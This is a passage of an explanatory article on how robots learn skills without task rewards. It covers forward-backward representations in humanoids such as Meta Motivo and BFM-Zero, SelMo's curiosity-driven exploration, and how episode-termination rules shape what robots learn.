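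Several of these methods limit the effect of model errors. DreamerV3's imagined sequences in the comparison were only 15 steps long, which left less time for errors to build up. CEE-US averages a plan's score over its five models when it performs a task, so a mistake in one of them counts for less. During exploration, the robot also carries out its plans and retrains on the results, which corrects many errors that make a plan look better than it is, but it doesn't retrain during a zero-shot test.

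Errors that make a plan seem uninteresting are harder to correct, as when the networks all predicted that the ball could pass through objects. If a humanoid's models all predict that a door handle never moves, the robot will discover the error only if it hits the handle by accident or gets a reward for touching things.

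## Training humanoids on recorded human motion without task rewards

A robot with a world model still has to use it to plan or train a new policy for each new task. With forward-backward representations, the robot does that work before it is given any task. It learns one policy that can carry out many behaviours, and a way to calculate which behaviour suits a given reward. The best-known humanoids trained this way also learned from recordings of people moving, so it is hard to tell how much they discovered for themselves.

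### Successor features

The approach starts from a prediction about where a policy leads. Suppose a robot in state s takes action a and then follows policy π. Its *successor measure* is the number of times it can expect to visit each set of states X, with later visits counting for less:

M^π(X | s, a) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_{t+1} ∈ X | s, a, π)

With a discount factor γ of 0.98, the discounted visits to all states add up to 50. If a humanoid bends its knees and then follows its policy, it might spend 40 of those discounted steps crouching and 10 standing. A reward of 1 per step for crouching makes the action worth 40, and the same reward for standing makes it worth 10. The predicted visit counts don't include the reward, so the robot can evaluate the action under a new reward without further practice.

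A humanoid has too many states to list. Successor features, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, replace the list with a few features φ, such as forward speed and head height. The robot predicts the discounted total of each feature:

ψ(s, a) = E[Σ_t γ^t φ(s_{t+1})]

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value of the action is the same weighted sum of these totals. Someone who decides that speed matters more than height only has to change the weights. But this calculation only evaluates a policy the robot already has, and somebody has to choose the features.

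### Forward-backward representations

In 2021, Touati and Ollivier proposed learning the features and a whole family of policies together. Each policy π_z has a code z, a list of d numbers. A backward network B turns any state into d numbers, and a forward network F does the same for a state, an action and a code. Training adjusts the two networks so that

M^{π_z}(s′ | s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀ B(s′) ρ(s′)

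where ρ(s′) is how common state s′ is in the robot's stored experience. The training signal comes from consistency. The visits predicted from now on should equal the next state plus γ times the visits predicted from there.

Multiplying both sides by a reward r and adding up over all states gives the value of an action:

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀ z_r, where z_r = average of B(s) r(s) over stored states

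The reward is now a list of d numbers, z_r, which is the same length as a code, so the method uses it as the code. During training, the method samples many codes and trains each policy π_z to choose the actions with the highest F(s, a, z)ᵀ z, so the policy for a real reward already exists when that reward arrives.

Suppose half the stored states are standing, with B = (1, 0), and half are crouching, with B = (0, 1). A reward of 1 for crouching gives the code (0, 0.5). If F is (20, 80) for bending the knees and (90, 10) for straightening them, bending has a value of 40 and straightening has a value of 5, so the robot crouches.

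A pose or a motion can also supply the code:

- For a pose, the code is B of that pose.
- For a motion, the program averages B over the next few frames, so the code changes as the motion goes on.

The method can find the best policy for any reward if the code has enough numbers and the stored experience covers every state. In practice, a code of a few hundred numbers can't represent every reward. If the robot has never done a handstand, a reward for handstands is zero at every stored state, so the calculation returns a code of zeros.

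### Meta Motivo

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) used recorded human motion to guide a simulated humanoid toward useful states. Its model, Meta Motivo, learned from 8,902 motion-capture clips totaling about 29 hours, including walking, dancing and household activities. The clips show how bodies moved but not the commands that would produce the movement, so the humanoid still had to learn by trial and error how to set its 69 joint commands.

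A discriminator provides the link to the recordings. It receives a state and a code, and estimates the probability D that the pair comes from a recording instead of the robot. (The code for a recording is the average of B over its frames.) The robot earns log(D/(1 − D)), which is positive when its movement looks more like the recordings than like its own usual behaviour. Because the discriminator also receives the code, walking well doesn't earn this reward when the code belongs to a dance. The policy maximises

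F(s, a, z)ᵀ z + α Q_D(s, a, z)

where Q_D is the expected sum of future discriminator rewards and α sets their weight.

Without further training, Meta Motivo averaged 61% of the score of TD3, a standard algorithm that trained separately on each of 45 rewards. It followed 83% of unseen motions and reached 48% of 50 target poses, compared with 98% of the poses for TD3. A larger network raised the average score to 72% of TD3's and the share of poses reached to 66%. When 50 people compared clips of the reward tasks, they found Meta Motivo more human-like 83% of the time and TD3 4% of the time. But the smaller model reached none of the lying or sitting poses, and Tirinzoni and colleagues acknowledge that Meta Motivo performs poorly on movements far from those in the recordings, especially on the ground.

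### BFM-Zero

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a real Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motor-driven joints. It used 40 recorded motions, each several minutes long, adapted to the robot's proportions.

A real robot can't measure everything that is available in a simulator, such as its exact height and the speed of every body part. BFM-Zero therefore limits the policy's input to what the G1 can sense: joint angles and speeds, the body's rotation speed, and the direction of gravity. The policy also receives the four previous sets of readings and commands, from which it can infer some of what the robot can't sense directly. The critics, the networks that estimate future rewards, also receive 463 numbers from the simulator. The robot doesn't need the critics after training, so this extra information can improve learning even though it isn't available on hardware.

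The researchers trained in 1,024 simulations at once and varied the physics between them. They changed the masses of body parts by up to 5%, shifted the centre of mass by up to 2 centimetres, varied friction, added sensor noise and pushed the robot. A policy that works across these variations is more likely to work on a real robot whose physics differs slightly from any of them.

They also penalised the robot for approaching its joint limits, changing commands abruptly, touching its own body, slipping, and placing its feet at bad angles. A further critic, Q_R, estimates these penalties, so the policy maximises

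F(s, a, z)ᵀ z + λ_D Q_D + λ_R Q_R

with small weights on the last two terms. None of the three terms refers to a task that the robot will later receive.

### Results in simulation and on the robot

The table compares the deployable BFM-Zero with a privileged version whose policy also received the simulator's information. The returns are averages over 24 rewards, with a maximum of 500. The errors combine all 29 joint angles, and an error of 1.1 corresponds to about 12 degrees per joint.

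| Version and test | Tracking error | Average return | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged, fixed physics | 1.07 | 299.3 | 1.03 |
| Deployable, randomised physics | 1.10 | 221.9 | 1.14 |
| Deployable, in a different simulator | 1.08 | 207.3 | 1.10 |
| Deployable, different simulator, new motions and poses | 1.03 | – | 1.47 |

The average return fell by 26%, from 299.3 with the privileged policy to 221.9 with the deployable one, while tracking hardly changed. The privileged policy had access to the full state and was trained and tested in a single unchanging simulation, whereas the deployable policy had only its sensor history and was trained and tested under varied physics. Because both the available information and the physics differed, the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the drop.

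Li and colleagues suggest that performance dropped most for rewards because many of them are sparse, so a slightly wrong movement earns nothing. The code for a reward is also an average over a random sample of stored states, and varied physics makes these states more erratic. When they repeatedly calculated the code for standing still, a few of the resulting policies did very badly.

On the real G1, one unchanged model followed dances, fighting moves and several styles of walking. Given a series of poses, it moved smoothly from one to the next, and settled near the target even when it couldn't match the pose exactly. Simple rewards for speed, wrist height or pelvis height made it walk, raise its arms, crouch or sit. Adding two rewards made it walk backwards with its arms raised. After researchers dragged it to the ground, it stood up and returned to its earlier pose.

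The researchers report no success rates for these demonstrations. They measured tracking error for six motions, and it averaged 1.14 on the robot and 0.80 in the randomised simulation. The error was 42% higher on the robot, though they consider the gap acceptable.

Changing the code can also adjust the robot's behaviour without retraining the networks. With an extra 4 kilograms on its torso, the robot lost its balance within 5 seconds of standing on one leg. A search in simulation found a better code for the same policy, and the robot then balanced for more than 15 seconds.

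### Why the practice takes place in simulation

BFM-Zero trained for about 192 million steps, which is 44 days of continuous movement at 50 steps a second. The D'Kitty robots took three days to collect just over eight hours of movement, and at that pace BFM-Zero's training would take more than a year.

Training on a real humanoid would also risk damaging it. The simulator started 30% of trials, more than 100,000 in total, from random falling positions. A simulator can put the robot into such a position instantly, whereas a person would have to drop a real one and pick it up again. Early policies also tend to make large, jerky movements, which wear out motors and could injure someone nearby.

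However, serious faults may not show up in simulation. When Li and colleagues removed the penalties, the simulated scores stayed about the same, and some improved, but the policy was highly unstable on the real robot. It used large commands that the simulator didn't model accurately, and it placed its feet less precisely than in simulation. Simulated scores alone are therefore weak evidence that a discovered skill will work on hardware.

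### Adding terrain and objects

BFM-Zero doesn't use a camera, so the robot can't detect a step before its foot hits it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) added a depth camera in *P-BFM* and trained the G1 in simulation on stairs, slopes, platforms and other terrain. The recordings were still of 40 motions on flat ground.

P-BFM separates the task from the movements needed to perform it. The backward network receives no information about terrain, so a reward for walking forwards gives the same code on any terrain. The policy combines this code with eight depth images from the last 0.7 seconds to determine where the robot puts its feet. The robot learned to lift its feet higher on stairs and change its stride on slopes, although no recording showed either behaviour.

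With codes alone, the robot tended to drift off course or step in place in front of an obstacle. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the policy a target heading and speed, and rewarded it for following them. On 994 unfamiliar motions across varied terrain, P-BFM's heading was off by 6.7 degrees on average, compared with 28.9 for UFO, an earlier forward-backward controller. In a separate test with pushes, P-BFM recovered 61% of the time, compared with 17% for UFO. UFO lacks both the camera and the instructions, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects. But P-BFM's recovery rate fell to 40% without the heading instruction alone, and to 43% without the speed instruction alone.

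Training P-BFM took about 10 hours on eight high-end graphics cards, for the same 192 million steps as BFM-Zero. A real G1 then climbed stairs, sat and lay down on uneven surfaces, and stepped over a block to regain its balance after a kick. As with BFM-Zero, the real-world tests were demonstrations without measured success rates. The rewards for heading and speed make P-BFM's training closer to ordinary task training, since following a commanded direction is a task.

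Other systems from autumn 2026 extend the approach. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-BFM*, added the position of a box and the robot's contact with it to the state, and also used recordings of people handling boxes. The robot managed to carry a box in 94.3% of trials, and in 89.3% after falling. A method that relied on a planner succeeded in 1.3% after falls. A real G1 also pushed and kicked boxes. Someone still has to write separate rewards for stages such as grasping, carrying and lowering, but the robot doesn't have to train on them. *CrossBFM* (2026) uses one set of codes for humanoids with different bodies. *BeJEPA* (2026) combines learning about single steps with learning about distant goals, and reports better results than a version of BFM-Zero retrained with the robot's position in the world.

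### Training without the recordings

Li and colleagues varied the amount of motion data from about one hour to nine, but never trained without it. Tirinzoni and colleagues tested Meta Motivo's training method with the motion data removed. They also tested METRA, the skill-discovery method that rewards distance, on the same simulated humanoid.

| Method | Average return | Poses reached | New motions followed |
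|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward with recordings | 151.7 | 48% | 83% |
| Forward-backward without recordings | 24.5 | 0% | 0% |
| METRA with recordings | 38.0 | 24% | 56% |
| METRA without recordings | 6.4 | 0% | 0% |

Without recordings, the forward-backward humanoid learned to get roughly upright but couldn't stay that way. METRA learned to lie on the floor in different positions, which is a version of the elbow problem. (Its returns are less informative than those in the other columns because METRA has no reliable way to turn a new reward into a code.) When the researchers let METRA's representation use only the speed of the pelvis, the humanoid traveled in different directions. Restricting what counts as different can replace some of the guidance from recordings, though that restriction also comes from a person.

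These results don't show that humanoids need human examples to learn. The forward-backward version without recordings explored by adding random noise to its commands, and Tirinzoni and colleagues blame this for its failure. On a simpler two-legged walker, the same method scored 0.19 without recordings, where 1 is the score of an expert trained on each task. It scored 0.52 when it learned from data collected with a Random Network Distillation bonus, and 0.71 with demonstrations and the discriminator, so better exploration closed more than half of the gap. The demonstrations came from policies trained with task rewards, which gave the version that scored 0.71 an advantage.

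An intrinsic reward can also be based on the forward-backward networks' uncertainty. In *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) sent the agent where its value estimates were most uncertain. It learned good policies from less data than with other exploration methods.

Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot with no recordings at all. With randomly chosen codes, its experience became less varied over time and it dragged its feet. A reward for natural movement stopped the dragging but made exploration even worse, probably because standing still also earned a good score. The researchers then had the robot choose rarely visited states as goals, with probability proportional to

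(q(s) + ε)^(−β)

where q(s) estimates how common state s is in past experience, ε is a small constant, and β sets how strongly the robot prefers rare states. If β is 1 and ε is negligible, a state that is ten times rarer is ten times as likely to become a goal. With this change, the policies explored more widely and worked on a real robot without further training. The reward for natural movement remained, so this robot also had human guidance about how to move.

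Three results are good evidence that the humanoids do more than replay recordings. When Tirinzoni and colleagues removed the forward-backward term from the policy's objective and kept the discriminator, both reward and tracking scores fell. Most of the behaviours that Li and colleagues produced from random codes differed noticeably from the nearest recording. P-BFM also had to learn stair climbing through practice, because the recordings were made on flat ground.

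Besides shaping the robot's style, the recordings give it experience of useful states before it has any skill, which sparse rewards and random movement fail to provide. In BFM-Zero, some trials start with a fall, and most of the others start from a moment in a recording, so the robot can start halfway through a dance step that it could never have reached by chance. The forward-backward part of BFM-Zero's reward is intrinsic because it uses features learned from the robot's own experience, but the discriminator's reward isn't, because it depends on what people did.

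None of these studies tested a humanoid that had no recordings and explored by choosing rare goals. Hu and colleagues' robot chose rare goals, but it had four legs, which makes balancing much easier. The humanoid that failed without recordings explored only through random noise.

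## How skills emerge before the first task success

The simulated humanoid that trained without recordings of people couldn't stay upright. A smaller one, trained with only a curiosity reward and no recordings or task, learned to balance on one foot, sit down and leap backwards. But curiosity wasn't its only help. A robot's body, surroundings, sensors and the rules of its simulation could each account for part of what it learns, and another robot might lack some of these advantages.

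### The SelMo experiment

Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, trained two simulated robots with a method they call SelMo, for "self-motivated". The reward is the squared error of a forward model f, passed through a function that limits its size:

r = tanh(η ‖f(s, a) − s′‖²)

Here η is 10, and the program scales every sensor reading to between −1 and 1. A movement with a squared error of 0.1 earns a reward of 0.76. Once practice has cut the error to 0.01, the same movement earns 0.10. An error of 1 earns almost 1, so movements that the model predicts very badly earn only about a third more than moderately surprising ones.

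The robot doesn't receive its reward at the moment it acts. Instead, the program runs this loop:

1. It stores the robot's experience in pieces of 50 steps.
2. The forward model draws 64 pieces at random. The program rewards each step according to the model's current error, then trains the model on the pieces.
3. The rewarded pieces go into a second memory, from which the policy learns. This memory discards its oldest pieces first.

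The second memory holds 50,000 pieces, so the rewards in it come from about 780 successive versions of the forward model. A behaviour therefore keeps earning reward for a while after the model has learned to predict it, which may help the robot become fluent at it before moving on.

One robot was a JACO arm with six joints and a three-fingered gripper (9 degrees of freedom in total). It worked in a bin with sloped walls that held a red cube and a blue cube. The other was an OP3, a humanoid with 20 motor-driven joints, on a flat floor. Each trained for 100,000 episodes. The arm's episodes lasted 20 seconds each, for a total of 23 days of movement. The humanoid's lasted up to 10 seconds each, for a total of at most 12 days.

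| Episodes so far | Arm | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15,000 | Pushes both cubes around, then up the sloped walls, where they are easier to pick up | Learns to balance in about 2,000 episodes, then stumbles forwards and backwards |
| 15,000 | Comes to prefer the red cube and lifts it for a sustained period | |
| 25,000–30,000 | Lifts a cube reliably without using the slopes | Swings its arms to take bigger steps |
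| 40,000 | Takes cubes out of the workspace and carries them long distances | Balances on one foot, learns to catch itself when falling backwards, and so discovers sitting |
| 55,000 | | Goes back to walking, now with quick turns and safe backward leaps |
| 70,000 | Balances cubes on their edges and corners | Goes back to balancing, with bent knees and stretches |
| 80,000 | Starts moving both cubes at once | |

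The order and timing in the table come from one run (a single random seed) per robot, though Groth and colleagues report that varied behaviour emerged consistently. They identified most of the behaviours by watching the robots. Their measurements covered reaching, lifting and walking, but not sitting or leaping.

Another run might produce quite different behaviour. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017), simulated humanoids rewarded for speed moved in significantly different ways depending on the random seed. The results also depended on the exploration strategy, the reward and the rule for ending an episode.

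### A reward that moves on

The forward model's errors shrink with practice, so SelMo's reward encourages the robot to try something else. The order in which the skills emerged is weak evidence that this incentive mattered. An arm has to touch a cube before it can lift it, so almost any reward that led to lifting would have led to touching first. The same caveat applies to the AIBO dog's phases in the Playground Experiment and to the door-opening robot that played with the handle before it moved the door.

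The skills the robots abandoned are better evidence. The humanoid could already walk when it switched to exercises on the floor, and it later went back to walking. A fixed reward for walking would not have led it to stop. But Groth and colleagues didn't test a version whose forward model stops learning, so their results don't show how much the robot would learn with a fixed reward.

### Objects, sensors and sloped walls

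Groth and colleagues suggest that lifting the cube reinforced itself because it changed the cube's height, which the forward model had not yet learned to predict. The sensor readings show how strong this effect could be. There are 72 of them, 24 for the arm and gripper and 24 for each of the two cubes. Moving the gripper through empty space changes 27 readings, 21 for the arm and gripper and 6 for the cubes' positions relative to the gripper. Picking up a cube can change 16 more, 3 from the fingertips and 13 for the cube's position, orientation and speeds, which brings the total to 43.

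This pull depends as much on the sensors as on the cubes. The simulator supplied each cube's position directly. Robots with less direct information, such as Plan2Explore's camera-guided arm at the desk and the gripper whose bonus left out touch, have explored objects less. Both used ensemble disagreement instead of prediction error, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sensors.

Curiosity can lead an agent that sees only images to interact with objects when the objects are most of what moves. In one test, Burda and colleagues gave a curious agent a paddle and two balls, with 25 possible movements and only pixels as input. It learned to intercept and hit the balls.

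The bin's sloped walls, perhaps unintentionally, gave the arm an intermediate step in learning to lift. The arm first picked up cubes by pushing them up a slope, and only later lifted them from the flat floor. It might have learned to lift in a bin with vertical walls too, but Groth and colleagues don't report trying one.

### The body's own contribution

Some coordination may come from the body and its controllers. The humanoid's commands set joint angles, and a filter smooths them, so even random commands produce fairly gentle motion. With DEP, the controller that finds coordinated movements from muscle feedback, a body can move in varied and organised ways without any reward.

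The humanoid needed about 2,000 episodes to learn to balance, so its body alone can't explain that skill. It is harder to tell whether the body alone explains the arm swings and stumbling steps. A fair test would be to run DEP or smoothed random commands on the same robot and count how many of the named behaviours appear.

### How ending an episode punishes a fall

The humanoid started every episode standing. If its hips tilted more than 15 degrees from upright, the episode ended. This rule seems meant to save computing time, but it also discourages falling.

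SelMo's reward is never negative. Suppose ordinary movement earns 0.2 per step, the discount factor is 0.99, and the learning algorithm counts no reward after an episode ends, as is common. Staying upright is then worth about 20 in discounted reward. Falling takes perhaps half a second, or 10 steps. Even if each step earned the maximum reward of 1, the fall would bring in only about 9.6, so the robot does better by staying up. Groth and colleagues attribute the early balancing partly to this, since longer episodes give the robot more chances to collect reward.

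*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) describes the underlying error, which is to assign zero value to whatever would have followed the end of an episode. If every reward is positive, that value should be positive too, so zero is an underestimate. The agent then avoids ending the episode when rewards are positive and tries to end it when they are negative. Subtracting 1 from SelMo's reward at every step would not change how the steps rank by surprise, but the humanoid would then do best by falling over as fast as possible.

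*DERAIL* (2020) reduces the problem to three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or step into the third, which ends the episode. It should keep going when each step earns +1 and stop when each step earns −1. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards long episodes gets the +1 version right whether or not it has learned anything about the reward. Similarly, a humanoid's balancing may not show that it has learned from the reward, because the bias happens to favour the skill that observers hope to see.

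The bias does harm when success ends the episode. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested agents that learn from demonstrations on simple navigation tasks. When rewards were always positive, the agents stayed in every environment until the time limit and never learned the task. A curious robot could learn to keep a door shut for the same reason if opening it ended the episode.

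Ending episodes early also changes the robot's training data. *DeepMimic* (2018), which taught simulated characters to imitate motion clips, points out that data from early in training would otherwise consist mostly of characters struggling on the ground. With this rule, nearly all of the OP3's experience came from standing or nearly standing, so its policy and forward model could specialise in the states from which walking is possible.

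The designers specified part of the balancing skill by requiring the hips to stay within 15 degrees of upright. They didn't specify how to do this, or require the robot to swing its arms or stand on one leg. Sitting came partly from the rule and partly from the robot's own exploration, because it let the robot reach the floor without tilting its hips too far. Under a different rule, such as a minimum head height, the robot might never have learned to sit.

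Some engineers now explicitly use such rules to teach robots. *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines them with task rewards to teach a humanoid to ride a skateboard without recorded examples.

### Experiments that removed the signal or the rule

In 2018, Burda and colleagues noted that an agent rewarded only for staying alive, with 1 for every step, can get a high score in games such as *Breakout*. They therefore removed the end-of-episode signal, so that the value function continued past each death. The agent then treated death as another transition, which it had reason to avoid only if it was boring.

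The curious agents learned to avoid dying even though no signal marked a death, because dying sent them back to the familiar start of the game. With 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, a curious *Super Mario Bros.* agent discovered 11 levels. When two curious agents played *Pong* against each other, their rallies grew so long that the emulator broke down.

The experiments by Burda and colleagues don't show that a curious humanoid would learn to stay upright. They removed the end-of-episode signal but still returned the agent to the start, which mildly punishes a curious agent because the start is familiar. Their closest test to a humanoid was a simulated ant with eight joints and four legs to balance on, which learned something like walking from images. Because the ant could walk in any direction, the researchers had no good measure of its exploration and relied on video.

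In a later experiment without the rule, Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (*Constrained Skill Discovery*, 2024) trained the four-legged ANYmal robot with an intrinsic reward that is related to METRA's and is also always positive. With this reward alone, the simulated robot fell down and rolled around a little. It learned to walk when they added only a rule that ended the episode if its body touched the ground. A further reward for keeping its hips and shanks off the ground greatly improved the policy.

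Atanassov and colleagues explain that a fallen ANYmal has great difficulty moving or getting up, so a policy that converges on lying down rarely discovers anything better. They conclude that hand-designed rewards aren't essential for discovering how to walk. Their extra rewards weren't essential, but the rule that replaced them was also designed by hand, and without it the robot rolled instead of walking. The rule both punishes falling and produces cleaner training data, and the experiment doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

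Two-legged bodies seem to need such help at least as much. Atanassov and colleagues report that METRA's policy settles on rolling if it gets no bonus for staying upright, and that an earlier method used that bonus to get good behaviour from a humanoid. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment in which Batra and colleagues searched for as many different humanoid gaits as possible, telling them apart by how long each foot touched the ground. Without the usual minimum height, the humanoid dropped to the floor at once and propelled itself with its hips, torso and hands in the air. Neither case used a reward for prediction error, but they make it unlikely that the OP3 would have learned to stand and walk in the same way if it had been free to lie on the floor.

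### Why skills vanish

A single policy network produces all of a SelMo robot's behaviour. Once the arm has lifted the red cube many times, carrying it out of the workspace yields more reward than lifting it, so training adjusts the network towards carrying. This changes the same weights that produced the lift, and Groth and colleagues describe the new behaviour as overwriting the old one. The reward does not prevent this, because a skill yields almost no reward once the model can predict its results, however useful the skill might be later.

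A forward model can forget too, which could explain why the humanoid went back to balancing. The model's memory holds 50,000 pieces of recorded episodes and replaces old ones at random. If every episode ran its full length, 12,500 episodes would add 50,000 new pieces, and only about a tenth of the pieces from around episode 40,000 would remain by episode 70,000. The model may have become worse at predicting one-legged balance, so balancing became surprising again. However, Groth and colleagues didn't report the model's error on old skills, and the new knee bends and stretches would have earned some reward even without forgetting.

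### Saving snapshots

SelMo saves a copy of the policy every 100 episodes, so a skill survives in the copy after the robot has lost it.

To test whether the copies were useful, Groth and colleagues gave the arm a new task, lifting the red cube. A new policy started from scratch, alongside five randomly chosen snapshots that training left unchanged. A higher-level controller could use any of the six. The researchers compared snapshots from three periods of exploration:

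- early, up to 10,000 episodes
- middle, from 10,000 to 20,000
- late, from 20,000 to 30,000.

They also trained the arm with SAC-X, an earlier method, using hand-designed auxiliary rewards for reaching and moving the red cube. Each version ran with five seeds. Middle and late snapshots sped up learning considerably, roughly matching the hand-designed rewards, and learning was fastest with the middle ones. Early snapshots helped less, which is consistent with the benefit coming from lifting skills that the arm discovered only later.

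This is good evidence that curiosity produced something reusable, though the test was favourable because lifting was the skill that had emerged during exploration, and some snapshots could already do it. The snapshots also took up to 30,000 episodes of practice to produce, which the hand-designed rewards didn't require. The comparison didn't include a version without snapshots, so we can't tell how much even the early ones contributed.

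A full run produces 1,000 snapshots, and the method has no way to pick out the ones worth keeping. Tests for reaching or walking cover only a fraction of what the robots did, and writing a test for every possible skill would require the work that curiosity was meant to save. Skill discovery avoids part of the problem by giving each behaviour its own code within one network. Groth and colleagues also suggest keeping old versions of the forward model, whose errors could serve as different rewards.

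### Curiosity in a robot that follows instructions

SelMo has no version without curiosity to compare it with, but Tinker and colleagues tested a simulated robot with and without curiosity. The robot resembled a small truck crane, with two wheels, a two-jointed arm, a camera of 16 by 16 pixels and 16 touch sensors. In each trial it received an instruction such as "push left magenta dumbbell" and had 30 steps to carry it out. Six verbs, six colours and five shapes made 180 possible instructions, and the robot practised 60 of them.

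The robot had three sources of reward:

- an extrinsic reward for doing what the instruction said
- a curiosity reward for observations that changed its internal estimate of the situation
- a reward for motor entropy, which means varying its actions at random.

After 60,000 trials, robots with full curiosity carried out 85.1% of the instructions they had never practised, compared with 41% for robots without curiosity. Each figure is an average over ten robots. The robots without curiosity reached 80.8% after 120,000 trials, so curiosity roughly halved the practice needed.

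Motor entropy was part of the reward in every version, so the experiment can't show what it contributed. Tinker and colleagues say both rewards mattered in their earlier maze experiments. They also tried a standard algorithm that rewards random action but has no curiosity or forward model. It failed almost completely on the full set of instructions, but the lack of a forward model could explain this as much as the lack of curiosity.

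The researchers expected simple actions to develop before complex ones. Pushing an object left or right did develop more slowly. But they found no clear difference between watching an object, being near it, touching its top and pushing it forward, even though a robot has to get near an object before it can touch it. They suggest that the surroundings, the reward and what the robot can easily perceive may also affect the order. The scoring rules may have affected it too, because a robot that met the conditions for touching the top got no credit for a push.

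Halfway through training, the robots often did something other than the instructed action. *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, a release from OIST, the team's institute in Okinawa, describes them knocking objects over, which no instruction required. This resembles the play of SelMo's arm. But these robots could earn a task reward from their first trial, so their play isn't evidence of what emerges before any task reward.

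A second voice also guided the robots' curiosity. Whenever a robot completed any of the six named actions, even the wrong one, this voice said which action it was. Because it spoke only then, it led curious robots towards those six actions. Robots with full curiosity, which covered the voice as well as sight, touch and joint readings, did better than robots whose curiosity covered only the physical senses.

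### Comparisons that would separate the sources

Each possible source of emergent skill could be tested by changing only that source. Researchers have run some of these experiments, mostly on other robots or with other rewards.

| Possible source | Comparison that would test it | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| A reward that moves on | Curiosity against no curiosity, and against a forward model that stops learning | Tinker and colleagues ran the first, with a task reward present |
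| Objects and the sensors that report them | The same cubes, with their readings removed from the forward model | Touch experiments that varied which senses the bonus covered |
| Sloped walls | The same bin with vertical walls | None reported for SelMo |
| Body mechanics | Smoothed random commands or DEP on the same robot | DEP on muscle-driven bodies |
| Punishment for falling | The same restarts, with the value function running on past the end | Burda and colleagues, in games and on the ant |
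| Training data from upright states | Falls that continue, and episodes that start lying down | Atanassov and colleagues let falls continue, on a four-legged robot |

The most useful missing experiment would train the OP3 with SelMo's reward in three ways: with the original rule, with restarts but no penalty for them, and with no restart after a fall. If the robot still learned to balance in the second version, curiosity and good training data would be enough to explain that skill. If it also learned to get up and walk in the third, curiosity would explain most of the result. Each version would need several seeds, because a skill could fail to appear in a single run by chance rather than because of the rule.
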